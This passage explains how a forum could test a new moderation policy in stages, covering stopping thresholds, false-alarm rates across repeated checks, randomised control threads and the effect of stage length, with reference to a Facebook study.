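For example, the forum could apply the policy to 50 heated threads and stop if 33 or more turn hostile. About 53% of heated threads turn hostile under the current moderators. If a missing input kept the new policy from ever acting, 70% would turn hostile, and the forum would stop the policy about 78% of the time. It would also stop a policy exactly as good as the moderators about 5% of the time, by chance. If the forum instead used 100 threads and stopped at 62 or more, it would catch the broken policy about 97% of the time, with a similar rate of false alarms.

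Each check adds a chance of a false alarm. With five stages, each using new threads and a 5% false-alarm rate, the team would have about a 23% chance of stopping a policy that was no worse than the moderators. It can reduce that chance by setting a lower false-alarm rate for each stage, but a harmful policy would then take longer to detect.

Each stage also needs a randomised group of threads under the old policy, because an election or a news story could raise hostility under either policy. The results can depend on how long a stage lasts. In the Facebook study, a one-week stage would have shown a clear drop in commenting among first-time offenders, but the 28-day results showed no clear drop. Other costs could take months to appear, such as regular members leaving because they find the moderation intrusive, so the platform should keep a small group under the old policy after releasing the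 new one everywhere else.
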